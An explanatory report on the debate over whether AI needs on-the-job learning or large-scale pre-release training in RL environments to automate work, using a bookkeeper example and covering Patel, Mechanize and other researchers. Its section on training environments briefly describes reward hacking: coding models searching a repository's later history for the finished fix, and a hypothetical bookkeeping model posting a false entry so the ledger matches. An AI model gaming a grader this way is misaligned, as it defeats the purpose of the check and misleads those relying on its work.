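# Learning on the Job or Training in Advance: Two Routes to Automating Work with AI

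## What the dispute is about, and the terms it uses

AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train a model on enormous amounts of text and many simulated tasks, release it, and then mostly run it unchanged. Since 2025, researchers and writers have disagreed about whether such models can take over whole jobs. Some argue that they cannot, because workers are valuable mainly for what they learn on the job. Others argue that enough varied practice before release will produce models that don't need such learning, or that can learn what they need while doing a task.

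### One job as an example

A bookkeeper starting at a small building firm may already know double-entry accounting and have used similar software. In her first six months, she learns mostly about the firm: one timber supplier sends every invoice twice, the owner wants van repairs booked as maintenance because of an old quarrel with the tax office, and the site managers hand in receipts only when someone phones them. This knowledge of one employer's people, systems, history and standards is called *organisational context*. She also gets quicker at the work and begins to guess correctly where errors will be.

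Patel (2025), a podcast host and essayist whose writing did much to start the dispute, set his test for an AI employee at the same six-month mark. By then, it should understand an employer's preferences as deeply as a human hire would. To replace the bookkeeper, a system would need her accounting skills and the ability to keep a month-end close on track over days of work. It would also need to learn about the timber supplier and retain that knowledge into the seventh month.

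Published tests cover the accounting best. DualEntry, an accounting-software company, ran 19 general-purpose models through 101 workflows, from classifying transactions to bank reconciliation and the month-end close, and reported accuracy of 77.3 percent, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. The company has a commercial interest in showing that a bare model is not enough, and a score on a list of workflows does not show whether the system's sixth close at a firm would go better than its first. AccountingBench is closer to the actual job. Penrose, a New York company, built it from one year of a real business's records and had models close that business's books, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*.

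### How developers make a model

A model's *weights* are the numbers inside it that determine its output for a given input. Training sets them in stages. In *pre-training*, the model predicts very large amounts of text and other data piece by piece, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each prediction. The resulting model knows a lot but is not yet very useful as an assistant or an agent (a model that takes actions with software tools).

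*Reinforcement learning* (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the training program changes the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For some years the scores came mainly from human preferences between replies. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, made *RL with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) prominent, which uses tasks whose results a program can check. At first these were mathematics problems with known answers and code that must pass tests.

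The developer then releases the model with its weights fixed. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. One reason to keep the weights fixed is that malicious users could teach a constantly updating model to behave badly. Another is that even well-meaning users could damage it, because training a network on new material tends to destroy older abilities, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

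Developers release new versions often. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, observed in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* that long RL runs allow a company to take an intermediate version, finish it and ship it, so that customers see something resembling steady learning. But the gains come from the developer's own training programme. The building firm's corrections affect the next version only if the developer collects them and trains on them, along with other customers' corrections.

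### Inside one training environment

A *training environment* is a simulated workplace or program, with tasks and a grader, in which a model practises before release. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe environments where a model fixes a bug in a git repository, finds the cheapest flat on a copy of Airbnb, or builds a pivot table in a copy of Excel. An environment for our bookkeeper might train a model to do bank reconciliation, which is matching a firm's ledger to its bank statement.

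Its builder would first set up a starting state with a working copy of an accounting program, the March ledger of an invented firm, the bank statement, a folder of invoices and a few planted discrepancies. The builder usually packs all this into a container, a software bundle that runs the same way on any machine. The builder would then add tools, which are the actions the model can take, such as searching the ledger, opening an invoice, or posting and reversing an entry. The task is a written instruction to reconcile March, paired with a *grader*, the test, rubric or model that scores an attempt. Here the grader could be a short program that compares the corrected ledger with a reference solution.

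Training then runs the model on many copies of the same starting state. Each complete attempt is a *rollout*. Once the rollouts are graded, the update compares them with one another. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, each rollout's credit is essentially its score minus the average score of its group. Suppose one rollout in 64 succeeds and scores 1 while the rest score 0. The average is about 0.016, so the successful rollout gets credit of about 0.984 and each failure gets about −0.016. The update then makes the model more likely to do what the successful rollout did differently. If all 64 succeed, or all fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

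Builders therefore have to tune how hard the tasks are. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached about 70 percent. The interviewees worried most about *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Coding models have done this by searching a repository's later history for the finished fix. A bookkeeping model could do it by posting one false entry to make the ledger match the bank's records, if the grader checked only the balance.

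The interviewees said a task costs $200 to $2,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack around $300,000. Mechanize, a San Francisco company that sells environments to the laboratories and does not train models itself, has estimated that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. A badly built task can therefore waste more money in computing than the laboratory paid for the task.

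All of this requires a *replayable* task, meaning one that the laboratory can reset and attempt many times in parallel from the same starting state. The laboratory can run the invented firm's March ten thousand times, but the real building firm goes through March once, and its owner will not answer the same question 64 times.

### Three meanings of "continual learning"

If the owner tells an AI bookkeeper that van repairs count as maintenance, it books them correctly for the rest of the session because the correction stays in its *context window*, the text and data a model can take into account at once. This is *in-context learning*, improvement within a session that doesn't change the model's weights and is lost when the session ends. By early 2026, several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), according to Transformer. Two million tokens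 is about 25 novels' worth of text.

The system could instead write the rule into a file and read the file every morning. *Agent memory* covers notes, records and reusable instructions that an agent stores outside the model and reads again later. Chat products that remember a user's preferences do this with a separate database. Other agents summarise a long session when the context window fills up and carry on from the summary, which *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats as functionally the same as keeping notes. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) compares three more elaborate designs. ReasoningBank retrieves stored lessons from earlier tasks, GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the agent's standing instructions, and Meta-Harness edits instructions, memory files and the code that controls the agent. All of these methods leave the model's weights unchanged.

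*Weight updating in deployment* goes further. A person or an automatic process trains the model on its own record of work, so that it books van repairs correctly without a note. According to the same paper, retraining a large model after every session is prohibitively expensive, and training on a handful of recent interactions erodes general abilities. Companies have done it where data is plentiful. The programming tool Cursor updates its autocomplete model based on which suggested edits users accept or reject, over more than 400 million requests a day, but the model learns the same narrow skill from every user's data.

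Some designs are hard to classify. A system may save the model's internal activations, the temporary values it computes while reading, and reload them later. This is best counted as agent memory because no weights change. Google's Titans architecture is a limited case of weight updating, since it attaches a small module that adjusts its own weights during use while the main model stays frozen.

Writers have used "continual learning" for any of these. Lambert means models that their developers keep updating from use. Patel also uses this narrow meaning in his 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, but a year earlier he had made the broader complaint that models do not get better over time as a person would. Recent technical work tends to use the broad meaning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines the problem as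 increasing competence over time by any method, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts updates to an agent's stored state, its weights, or both. Older research mostly used the term for preventing catastrophic forgetting.

Much of the disagreement comes from this mixture of meanings. Someone who calls continual learning unnecessary may mean only that weights can stay fixed, and may be relying on good notes instead. Another person may call it indispensable and mean only that improvement has to last, which good notes might achieve. The two could agree about the bookkeeper and still disagree about whether continual learning is necessary. Forecasts are ambiguous for the same reason. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. An agent that keeps excellent files might or might not fulfil that prediction, depending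 on what the term means.

In this report, *on-the-job learning* means any lasting improvement that comes from doing the work, whether stored in memory or in the weights. In-context learning alone does not count because it does not last, though what is learned in context may later be stored in either place. The report uses "weight updating in deployment" for the narrow sense of "continual learning".

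### How the dispute arose

The technical starting point was o1 in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 with a paper that made a similar training method public. On 30 May 2025 the founders of Mechanize asked in *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) what it would take to replace software engineers completely. Patel's essay appeared on 2 June, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered it in the comments. On 20 June the Mechanize founders argued in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) for training across far more environments.

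In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems". In September The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. Patel published interviews with two founders of OpenAI on his Dwarkesh Podcast, Andrej Karpathy on 17 October and Ilya Sutskever on 25 November. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) returned to the subject on 2 December.

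The market for training environments consolidated in 2026. Mercor, a supplier of training data, bought the environment builder Deeptune in July (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). On 6 August, Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, relayed a Business Insider report of talks between Google and Mechanize. Patel (2026) published *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* a day later. By 12 September Google had completed a deal to hire Mechanize's staff, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which also cites Business Insider. Learning on the job drew investment too. Trajectory, a startup that retrains customers' models from feedback at work, raised $45 million, Inc. Russia reported.

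### Where the two sides differ

With the vocabulary settled, these disagreements remain:

- Advocates of on-the-job learning think organisational context makes up so much of a worker's value that no laboratory could supply it beforehand, while advocates of training in advance think general skill matters more and is cheaper to build once for everybody.
- They disagree over whether practice in thousands of environments produces competence at unfamiliar work or mainly at work resembling the practice.
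- One side expects long context windows and written notes to carry a model through months in a job, and the other expects some skills to survive only in the weights.
- They differ on *sample efficiency*, how much a learner improves from each example or attempt, and so on whether a single workplace could ever provide enough experience to train on.
- Some think ordinary work gives feedback sound enough to learn from, where others foresee reward hacking.
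- Those with short timelines often expect automated AI researchers to invent whatever learning method is missing, and Patel doubts that systems without the ability could find it.
- Slow adoption by businesses looks to one side like proof of missing abilities and to the other like the normal delay before firms reorganise around a new technology.

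## The case that automation needs AI that learns on the job

Patel has made this case in three essays, and his argument has changed. In June 2025 he complained that models do not get better with use. In December he argued that AI labs' heavy spending on training environments was a sign that they did not expect to have AI that learns on the job soon. By June 2026 he accepted that these environments are essential but argued that they are not enough. Several well-known researchers have reached similar conclusions, often for different reasons.

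### Why a worker is worth more after six months

In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel described spending over a hundred hours building small tools on language models for his podcast. He wanted models to tidy automatic transcripts, pick out clips worth posting, and write essays with him one passage at a time. Few office tasks suit language models better, yet he rated the results five out of ten. He was more bothered that they didn't improve. He could keep rewriting the instructions, but he couldn't give a model the general feedback that had made his human editors good. Those editors had noticed many small things for themselves and thought hard about what his audience liked.

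Patel concluded from this that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. He gave the example of a child learning the saxophone, who blows into the instrument, listens to the result and adjusts. He then imagined a different method, in which each student gets one attempt and leaves, and the next reads notes on what went wrong and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. He thought users of language models were stuck with this method, since all they could do was improve the prompt. In August 2026 he returned to the example with an endless line of students, and said that no text they could write would let the next one play well on the first try.

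The analogy is convincing for the saxophone because playing one is a bodily skill that is hard to describe in words, and because everyone in the queue is a beginner. A model that reads a predecessor's notes on a firm's ledger already knows bookkeeping, like an experienced player who joins a new band and is given its marked-up set list. A note would fully convey the rule about van repairs but might not convey a feeling for which clip an audience will enjoy. The analogy therefore supports Patel's argument for whatever a worker knows but cannot write down, though it doesn't show how large that part of a job is.

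Patel did notice models learning within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first suggestions were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result, the next suggestions improved, and then the session ended and the improvement went with it. Summaries of long sessions did not fully solve this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo an optimisation that he and it had worked out together, because the reason for it had dropped out of the summary. (This second example is weaker than the first. A better summary would have kept the reason.)

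Patel expected that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He was disagreeing with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who had said on Patel's podcast that even if progress stalled, collecting data on each white-collar task would be enough to automate such work within five years. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, thinks models stuck at roughly current levels without continual learning would still have a transformational impact. That is compatible with Patel's estimate, since losing even a fifth of white-collar employment would be an upheaval.

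Greenblatt's reply, in the comments under the essay on Dwarkesh Podcast, is more of a challenge. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful and had a similar median date for dramatic change. But he thought people on the job mostly notice, from a colleague's reaction or their own judgement, that something went well or badly and then update efficiently, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. On this view, models lag behind people in two measurable ways, though both gaps were narrowing. Models learn less from each example, and their judgement of their own work is less reliable when they are also trained against it.

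Greenblatt also doubted that on-the-job learning was the main obstacle for most useful tasks. In mid-2025, agents could not match a programmer given three hours, which is too little time to learn how a firm works. They failed because they were poor agents or got confused. This objection weakens as agents improve. Once a model matches a newcomer over a day of unfamiliar work, more of the gap between it and an established employee must come from what the employee learned over the following months.

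### The dilemma of December 2025

Six months later, Patel discussed the environments that laboratories were buying to teach models to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. A supply chain of companies had grown up to build them. He said he was confused by people who were enthusiastic about this and also expected *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) soon, by which he meant roughly a system that could automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs completely. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, building in the skills beforehand is pointless, because people do not practice with every piece of software they might one day use. If models will not soon learn that way, he argued, AGI is not close.

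He illustrates this with robotics. People need very little practice to do useful work with existing robots by remote control, so the hardware is already good enough. Robots lack AI that learns the way the person at the controls does, so companies have to go into a thousand homes to collect data on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

In a memorable example, a biologist at a dinner said that part of her recent work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel thought the exchange captured the whole disagreement. A model could learn the task, but the training would fit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and the biologist would have some other small task the next day. Patel called the necessary training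 loops "schleppy", meaning tedious to build, and said human workers are valuable because nobody has to build one for every small part of their job.

Much depends on how much work each training loop takes. Patel was picturing engineers who gather labelled slides, build a pipeline and test it, which would make no sense for a task that occupies one person for part of a week. In June he had considered whether a smarter model could take general feedback, write its own practice problems and train itself on them, but he thought this sounded really hard. Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning, run by the AI itself, would probably fix the podcasting tasks, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. If Greenblatt is right, the macrophage task would take some computing time and a few dozen corrections from the biologist, about as many as a new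 assistant would need.

Patel found support in a blog post by Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, who compared current training with *expert systems*, programs fashionable in the 1980s that engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing their rules down as code. AI labs now spend billions of dollars on doctors and people with PhDs who write questions and worked answers aimed at particular abilities, and the model learns to copy the reasoning. Millidge thought the need for so much effort suggested that models still lack the core of learning that an AGI must have, though he said it changed his forecast only slightly. He was right to be cautious, because trained models, unlike expert systems, can apply at least some of what they learn to cases nobody wrote down. How much they can do this is the main point in dispute.

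### What appears only in deployment

The audio version of *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* is dated 26 June 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast feed. The written text may be a little older, because the recordings of the two earlier essays came out three weeks and a month after their texts.

Patel first stated his opponents' argument better than he had in December. In the version Dwarkesh Podcast published, the laboratories are betting that millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach general problem-solving, such as how to make progress for weeks on an open-ended task despite errors and ambiguity. Models learn extremely inefficiently during training, but a laboratory pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The bet therefore depends on how well the finished model learns within a session. If an employee needs six months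 to become productive, a model's context window may one day hold six months of experience.

Patel answers partly that a laboratory cannot rehearse every skill, since nobody can rerun an election campaign a thousand times. He also argues that a laboratory learns only after release what happens inside the organisations that use its model, what they use it for, and what mistakes it makes there. He estimates, without giving a source, that 30 to 50 percent of a laboratory's computing goes to running models for customers, and that almost none of that work improves the models. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who keeps getting more classroom case studies but has never been allowed to take an internship.

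He then connected two problems that people often treat separately, sample efficiency (learning from little experience) and retaining what is learned. Every job and company is different, so each offers little experience to learn from. Models can learn from little experience in context, where one correction can be enough, but what they learn there is temporary and takes up a lot of memory. Training the weights makes learning permanent, but it needs far more data than one workplace produces. To learn a job, a system would need to learn permanently from little data. He thought this could be achieved by training a model to reproduce what it had worked out over a long session, or by having it rehearse in simulations it builds for itself.

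This describes well what is missing, but that does not prove it has to be stored in the weights. Someone could write down much of what Patel lists as visible only in deployment, such as how an organisation fits together and which failures are common there. It is much safer to claim that a laboratory cannot supply this information in advance than to claim that files cannot hold it.

In the essay, Patel also now concedes that environment training has produced an agent that can get its bearings on an unfamiliar problem, try different strategies and recover from setbacks. He argues that pre-training made models smart enough to become agents through reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning has made agents at least good enough to start getting real experience at work. In his sketch of late 2027, an AI works beside someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or down at the end. If the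 week went well, the underlying model absorbs what the AI learned and gets better at work close to what it practised, then at work close to that.

### Researchers with reasons of their own

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, rejects the split between training and use. He and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from human data is reaching its limits and that agents will come to learn mainly from their own long streams of experience, with rewards based on effects in the world. When Patel interviewed him in September 2025, Sutton said that language models imitate what people say and have no goal in the world to check their output against, and he pointed out that animals have no separate training phase.

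This view draws on the *Big World Hypothesis*, which Sutton developed with Khurram Javed and which holds that the world is always more complex than any agent can represent. If so, training can never be complete. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) used this idea in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, to argue that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual. They gave four reasons why the world after release differs from the world in training. First, the agent's own actions change it, as when a recommender shifts its users' tastes. Second, it changes by itself, through seasons, wear and new regulations. Third, the people in charge change their goals. Fourth, the agent meets situations that were not in any training run.

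Their claim applies only where a trustworthy reward signal is still available after release, a condition they call *measurable deployment*. They also exclude problems that an agent can solve outright, such as checkers, where a program that already plays perfectly has nothing to learn. In one of their best cases, in 2021 Lyft introduced a system for matching drivers with riders that kept updating from the results, and it brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. In another, Cursor releases and retrains its autocomplete model every 1.5 to 2 hours, and they credit the system with showing 21 percent fewer suggestions at a 28 percent higher acceptance rate.

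Both systems make a huge number of similar decisions and get quick feedback on each one. A bookkeeper at a building firm, by contrast, closes the books twelve times a year and may not hear about a mistake until the tax office writes. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that learning breaks down where rewards are absent or misleading. They also accept periodic retraining as a legitimate form of continual learning, and object mainly that people decide when it happens. They argue that training in advance speeds up early adaptation but cannot generalise well enough to replace later learning, because it covers only what the training phase contained. They leave open whether a finite context window could replace later learning.

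Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, made a different criticism when he told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", to quote the interview's subtitle. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for ten thousand hours and masters every technique, but has a worse career than a classmate who practised for a hundred and has some quality that carries over. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025), he considers 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026.

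Sutskever's picture of a superintelligence follows from this. He described something like a very capable and eager fifteen-year-old who does not yet know how to do any particular job, rather than a finished mind that knows every job when it ships. Its makers would send it out to become a programmer or a doctor, and its release would include a period of trial and error. He described clearly what a general learner would be, but he did not explain how to build one. He said he had ideas about that but was not free to discuss them.

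Andrej Karpathy is often counted on Patel's side, but he treats learning on the job as only one of several abilities that models lack. Willison, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes him as saying that an agent should be like an employee or an intern one would hire. He thought it would take about ten years to get there, partly because models could not reliably use a computer or remember what someone told them. He compared the context window to a person's day and suggested that sleep does something like distilling the day into the brain's weights, while models have no equivalent step. Yet he also thought the problems were tractable. Transformer reports his estimate that the field is "three or four or five" big papers from solving continual learning.

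Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes the most radical position. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* argues that language models cannot truly learn on the job at all. His central example is a program that learns the video game Breakout from nothing over a million steps, changing its weights as it goes. Suppose someone trains a language model to imitate the whole record of that program's play and then freezes the model's weights. The frozen model would have to use only temporary activations to reproduce the improvement that the original program achieved by changing its weights. Byrnes thinks this is impossible, and that training on records of people learning fails for the same reason.

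Byrnes illustrates this with linear algebra. He predicts that a model whose training data contained nothing on the subject, given several textbooks in its context window, could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Each sentence in them relates one unknown concept to another, and for every token the model has only one pass through a fixed number of layers to make sense of them all. A human student who spends weeks on the same books changes her brain as she goes, so she can understand page 200 when she reaches it.

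Critics reply that a model can write its conclusions into the context for later passes to start from, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that its own early layers can easily use. Byrnes answers that those explanations just add to the textbook, though he admits that nobody has run the experiment. He also calls his point narrow and tells readers not to conclude that language models cannot scale to superintelligence. Even if he is right, his argument matters most for work that requires new concepts. Learning that a timber supplier sends every invoice twice requires none, since the model already knows about invoices, suppliers and duplicates. Patel does not go as far as Byrnes and has written that he does not see architecture as the fundamental obstacle.

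### Testing the dilemma

Patel's December argument is the only one of these that claims to catch opponents in a contradiction, so its steps are worth writing out.

1. Either models will soon learn on the job much as people do, or they will not.
2. If they will, it is pointless to train skills into them beforehand.
3. If they will not, AGI is not close, because jobs consist largely of things that a worker learns only by doing them.
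4. Therefore nobody can consistently expect AGI soon and also think the present spending on environments worthwhile.

The conclusion follows from the premises if "learn much as people do" means the same thing throughout. But learning ability comes in degrees. Suppose we measure it by how many corrections a system needs before it handles a new local task reliably, and a good employee needs three. A system that needs thirty might still replace many bookkeepers if it already knew accounting. If it also had to learn a thousand elements of accounting from its employer, at thirty corrections each, the owner would have to correct it thirty thousand times. Its modest learning ability is therefore useful only with training in advance. The dilemma works only if any system that learns well enough to do the job also learns well enough to make prior training worthless.

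People are the best evidence that the middle range exists. They learn better from small amounts of experience than any model does, yet employers still prefer to hire bookkeepers who have studied bookkeeping. Much of human education is preparation that makes later learning quick, though Patel is right that nobody rehearses every program before starting work.

Patel's own forecasts also put the next several years in the middle range, with models learning on the job to some extent. In the December essay he compared continual learning to in-context learning, which became impressive with GPT-3 and has been improving ever since. He expected laboratories to release something called continual learning within a year and thought a human-level version could take another five to ten. By 2026 he was describing environment training as what makes an agent fit to start. The claim that a capable learner makes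 prior training pointless may hold for a perfect learner, but not for the ones he expects first.

Patel anticipated the objection that even if models could learn skills at work, it is cheaper to build those skills once than to relearn them at every company. He agreed about common tools such as browsers and terminals, but answered that people underrate how much of a job consists of company-specific skills. At the earlier figures for building an environment task and the computing to train on it, a skill that takes a thousand tasks costs $2.6 million to $4.4 million. If 100,000 firms that need bank reconciliation share that cost, each pays $26 to $44, less than the cost of an hour of an accountant's time in many places. A laboratory that needs a model to recognise macrophages on its own slides would have to pay the whole sum.

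So the cost objection refutes Patel's argument about shared skills but not his argument about local ones. However, if every copy of an AI could learn from what one copy learned at work, even shared skills would not need to be built in advance. One copy could learn bookkeeping at the first customer, and all the others would then have the skill. Patel counts this sharing among the main advantages an AGI would have. But few firms would agree to be that first customer and let a system learn double entry on their own books for the benefit of other firms.

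The remaining premise, that AGI is not close without human-like learning, is disputed on factual grounds. Greenblatt expects AIs to make up for poor sample efficiency with various tricks, including training in very large numbers of environments and learning a skill once for use in many places. One reader's reply to the December essay suggested that enough varied environments might produce agents that adapt to new situations and keep notes for themselves. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Patel called it an open empirical question how far such training generalises. Someone who expects it to generalise well can consistently hold short timelines and favour the spending, though they may be wrong.

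Patel also inferred what laboratories believe from what they buy. Automating AI research does not require teaching a model to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides, he reasoned, so laboratories that pay for such training must expect their models to keep generalising poorly. Other explanations fit the purchases equally well. By 2026 Patel himself was describing the training environments as a bet on general ability, with slide-making as one exercise among thousands. A laboratory with consultants among its customers also has a reason to teach slide-making now, whatever it expects its models to be able to learn by 2030.

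## The case that enough training environments will do

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, agree with Patel about most of what is wrong with current models. In May 2025 Erdil and colleagues observed that AI already beat most software engineers at narrow coding tasks, yet engineers had to supervise agents such as Claude Code very closely. They accepted that the algorithms behind these models learn far less efficiently than a human brain, and that reinforcement learning tends to produce models that excel at the tasks they practised and do badly on others. Patel attributes these weaknesses to a missing ability, while the founders saw "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem".

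### Why variety might produce a general agent

Erdil and colleagues asked readers to imagine training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980. Even with enough computing power, the model would have been poor because there was too little text. They thought agents had the same problem in 2025. The internet had enough text for models to learn language, but nobody had an equivalent supply of practice at working reliably through long tasks.

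A month later Barnett and colleagues compared the state of reinforcement learning to that of language models before GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Until then, developers pre-trained a model on general text and then tuned it separately for each task. GPT-3 was simply much larger, and it could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, often better than specially tuned models. The founders thought laboratories were still using reinforcement learning to tune models on small sets of narrow tasks. They expected training across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new work.

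The founders do not explain how practice in many places would teach a model to adapt, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A model that practises in one invented building firm, where a timber supplier sends every invoice twice, can score well by memorising that supplier. If it practises in five thousand invented firms, each with different oddities, memorising no longer helps, and the best-scoring attempts are the ones where it looks for duplicates, reads old correspondence and asks the owner before posting an entry. Reinforcement learning makes these habits more likely, and they would be useful in a real firm too. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. It directly produces quick adaptation within one attempt. To teach a model to keep what it finds out, a builder would also need environments that run over several sessions, where good notes from one session raise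 the score in the next.

Training environments are harder to produce than the web text GPT-3 learned from, which weakens the comparison. People wrote that text for their own purposes, so its variety cost the laboratories almost nothing. One scoring rule, how well the model predicted the next piece of text, worked for all of it, whereas someone has to build each environment and a grader for it. GPT-3 is good evidence that variety can turn narrow skills into general ones, but it doesn't show how much variety an agent needs, or whether anyone can build that much.

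Erdil and colleagues expected training to begin with recordings of professionals doing their jobs. By imitating these professionals, a model should succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to take over. The training environments would then grow richer and more varied until models no longer needed them. At that point, the founders wrote, developers could put models to work in the real world to "learn from their successes and failures", much as people do.

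The Mechanize founders think AI workers need to learn on the job, and that environments are the most plausible way to give models this ability. Patel's June 2026 essay also puts environments first and experience at work second. They still differ on the last step, learning permanently from little data. Patel thinks it needs methods that laboratories have yet to work out, while the founders expected the ability to emerge as training grew. The founders did not say whether a model would store what it learned in notes or in its weights.

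They also didn't expect this soon. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil guessed that an AI able to do everything a remote worker does would arrive around 2045, and Besiroglu put it about five years earlier. Both dates are well after Patel's even-odds date of 2032, so the people selling environments were more cautious than their best-known critic. They predicted that software engineering might be among the first white-collar jobs AI transforms but also among the last it fully automates, because engineers also define what to build and coordinate with other teams.

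### Ten thousand years of practice

Barnett and colleagues estimated how much practice their plan would take. They measured it in *task-time*, the time a person would need to do the same tasks. They started with DeepSeek's R1, which trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At an assumed five minutes each, these would take a person about 50,000 hours, or just under six years of continuous work.

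R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ computing operations. The founders considered a laboratory using as much computation for reinforcement learning as was then used to pre-train a leading model, about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. This thousandfold increase would require a thousand times as much practice, or roughly 6,000 years. They rounded this to 10,000 because they trusted only the order of magnitude. For comparison, they calculated that a person would need tens of thousands of years to type out GPT-3's training text of 300 billion tokens.

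The multiplication works only if the other quantities stay fixed. Total computing is the product of task-time, passes through the tasks, rollouts per task in each pass, and operations per minute of rollout. The founders said they were assuming that future training would resemble R1's in passes and rollouts, and that they had little data on whether it would. If a laboratory ran four times as many rollouts per task, the same computing budget would cover only about 1,400 years of tasks. A larger model uses more operations per word, so it would also use up the budget with less task-time.

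The bigger problem with reading the figure as a target is that the founders calculated how much practice would use up a given budget, not how much would make a model general. R1 had six years of task-time and generalised poorly. The calculation doesn't show that 10,000 years would be enough, or that 1,000 would be too few. The founders' confidence about how much practice is needed comes from the GPT-3 analogy.

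The estimate does help show what the plan would cost. Six thousand years of task-time is about 50 million hours, or a little over 6 million tasks that each take a person an eight-hour day. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain reported, these would cost $1.25 billion to $12.5 billion. A large laboratory could pay that, since Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development at around $19 billion. But day-long tasks are unlikely to be cheap. Their interviewees had seen prices of $20,000 for especially complex software tasks, and at that price the total would be $125 billion. The interviewees also complained that many environments on the market were buggy copies of websites, useless for training, and that quality was the hardest thing to maintain as production grew.

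### Training on copies of existing software

Barnett and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to supply training environments, which they call *replication training*. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write its own version. The grader runs both this version and the original, called the reference implementation, and checks that they behave identically. They suggested starting with small command-line tools that implement obscure hashing and encryption algorithms, then moving on to websites, professional software and games.

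Existing software would then be a large, ready-made source of training material for reinforcement learning, as existing text was for pre-training. A model copying a 10,000-line encryption tool would need habits that agents lacked in 2025: reading long instructions closely, working carefully for a long time, noticing its earlier mistakes and continuing when a version only looked finished.

The founders admitted that good tests still take a lot of engineering and that programmers seldom need to reproduce a program exactly, except in jobs such as moving old software to a new system. A further problem is that the specification removes the part of the work where an engineer finds out what somebody wants. In their May 2025 essay, the founders had listed things that graders struggle to judge, including whether an agent copes with a customer who has only a vague idea, whether others can maintain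 its code, and whether it avoids early decisions that are hard to reverse. Replication training leaves out all three, so a model could match an original program's behaviour perfectly with code that nobody else could understand.

In their essay, the founders doubted that replication training would be the last step before full automation of labour. They suspected that it would produce systems able to finish very complex software projects from precise designs, but not systems competent at high-level management or at planning outside software. They hoped it would be a bridge to the next training method, as pre-training had been a bridge to replication training. So on their own account, nobody had yet designed the kind of environments that would be enough.

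Since then the company has put more weight on quality. Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* argued that low-paid contractors doing narrow labelling work had been good enough for early chatbots, but that teaching a model to run a large software project takes highly skilled, full-time specialists. The company's description of the job for new engineers compares each task to a take-home assessment for a coding agent, with a prompt, time and space to work, and a grader or rubric. This approach is hard to reconcile with the volumes in the June 2025 essay. Specialists who spend days on each task would take a very long time to write 6 million of them, unless AI does much of the writing.

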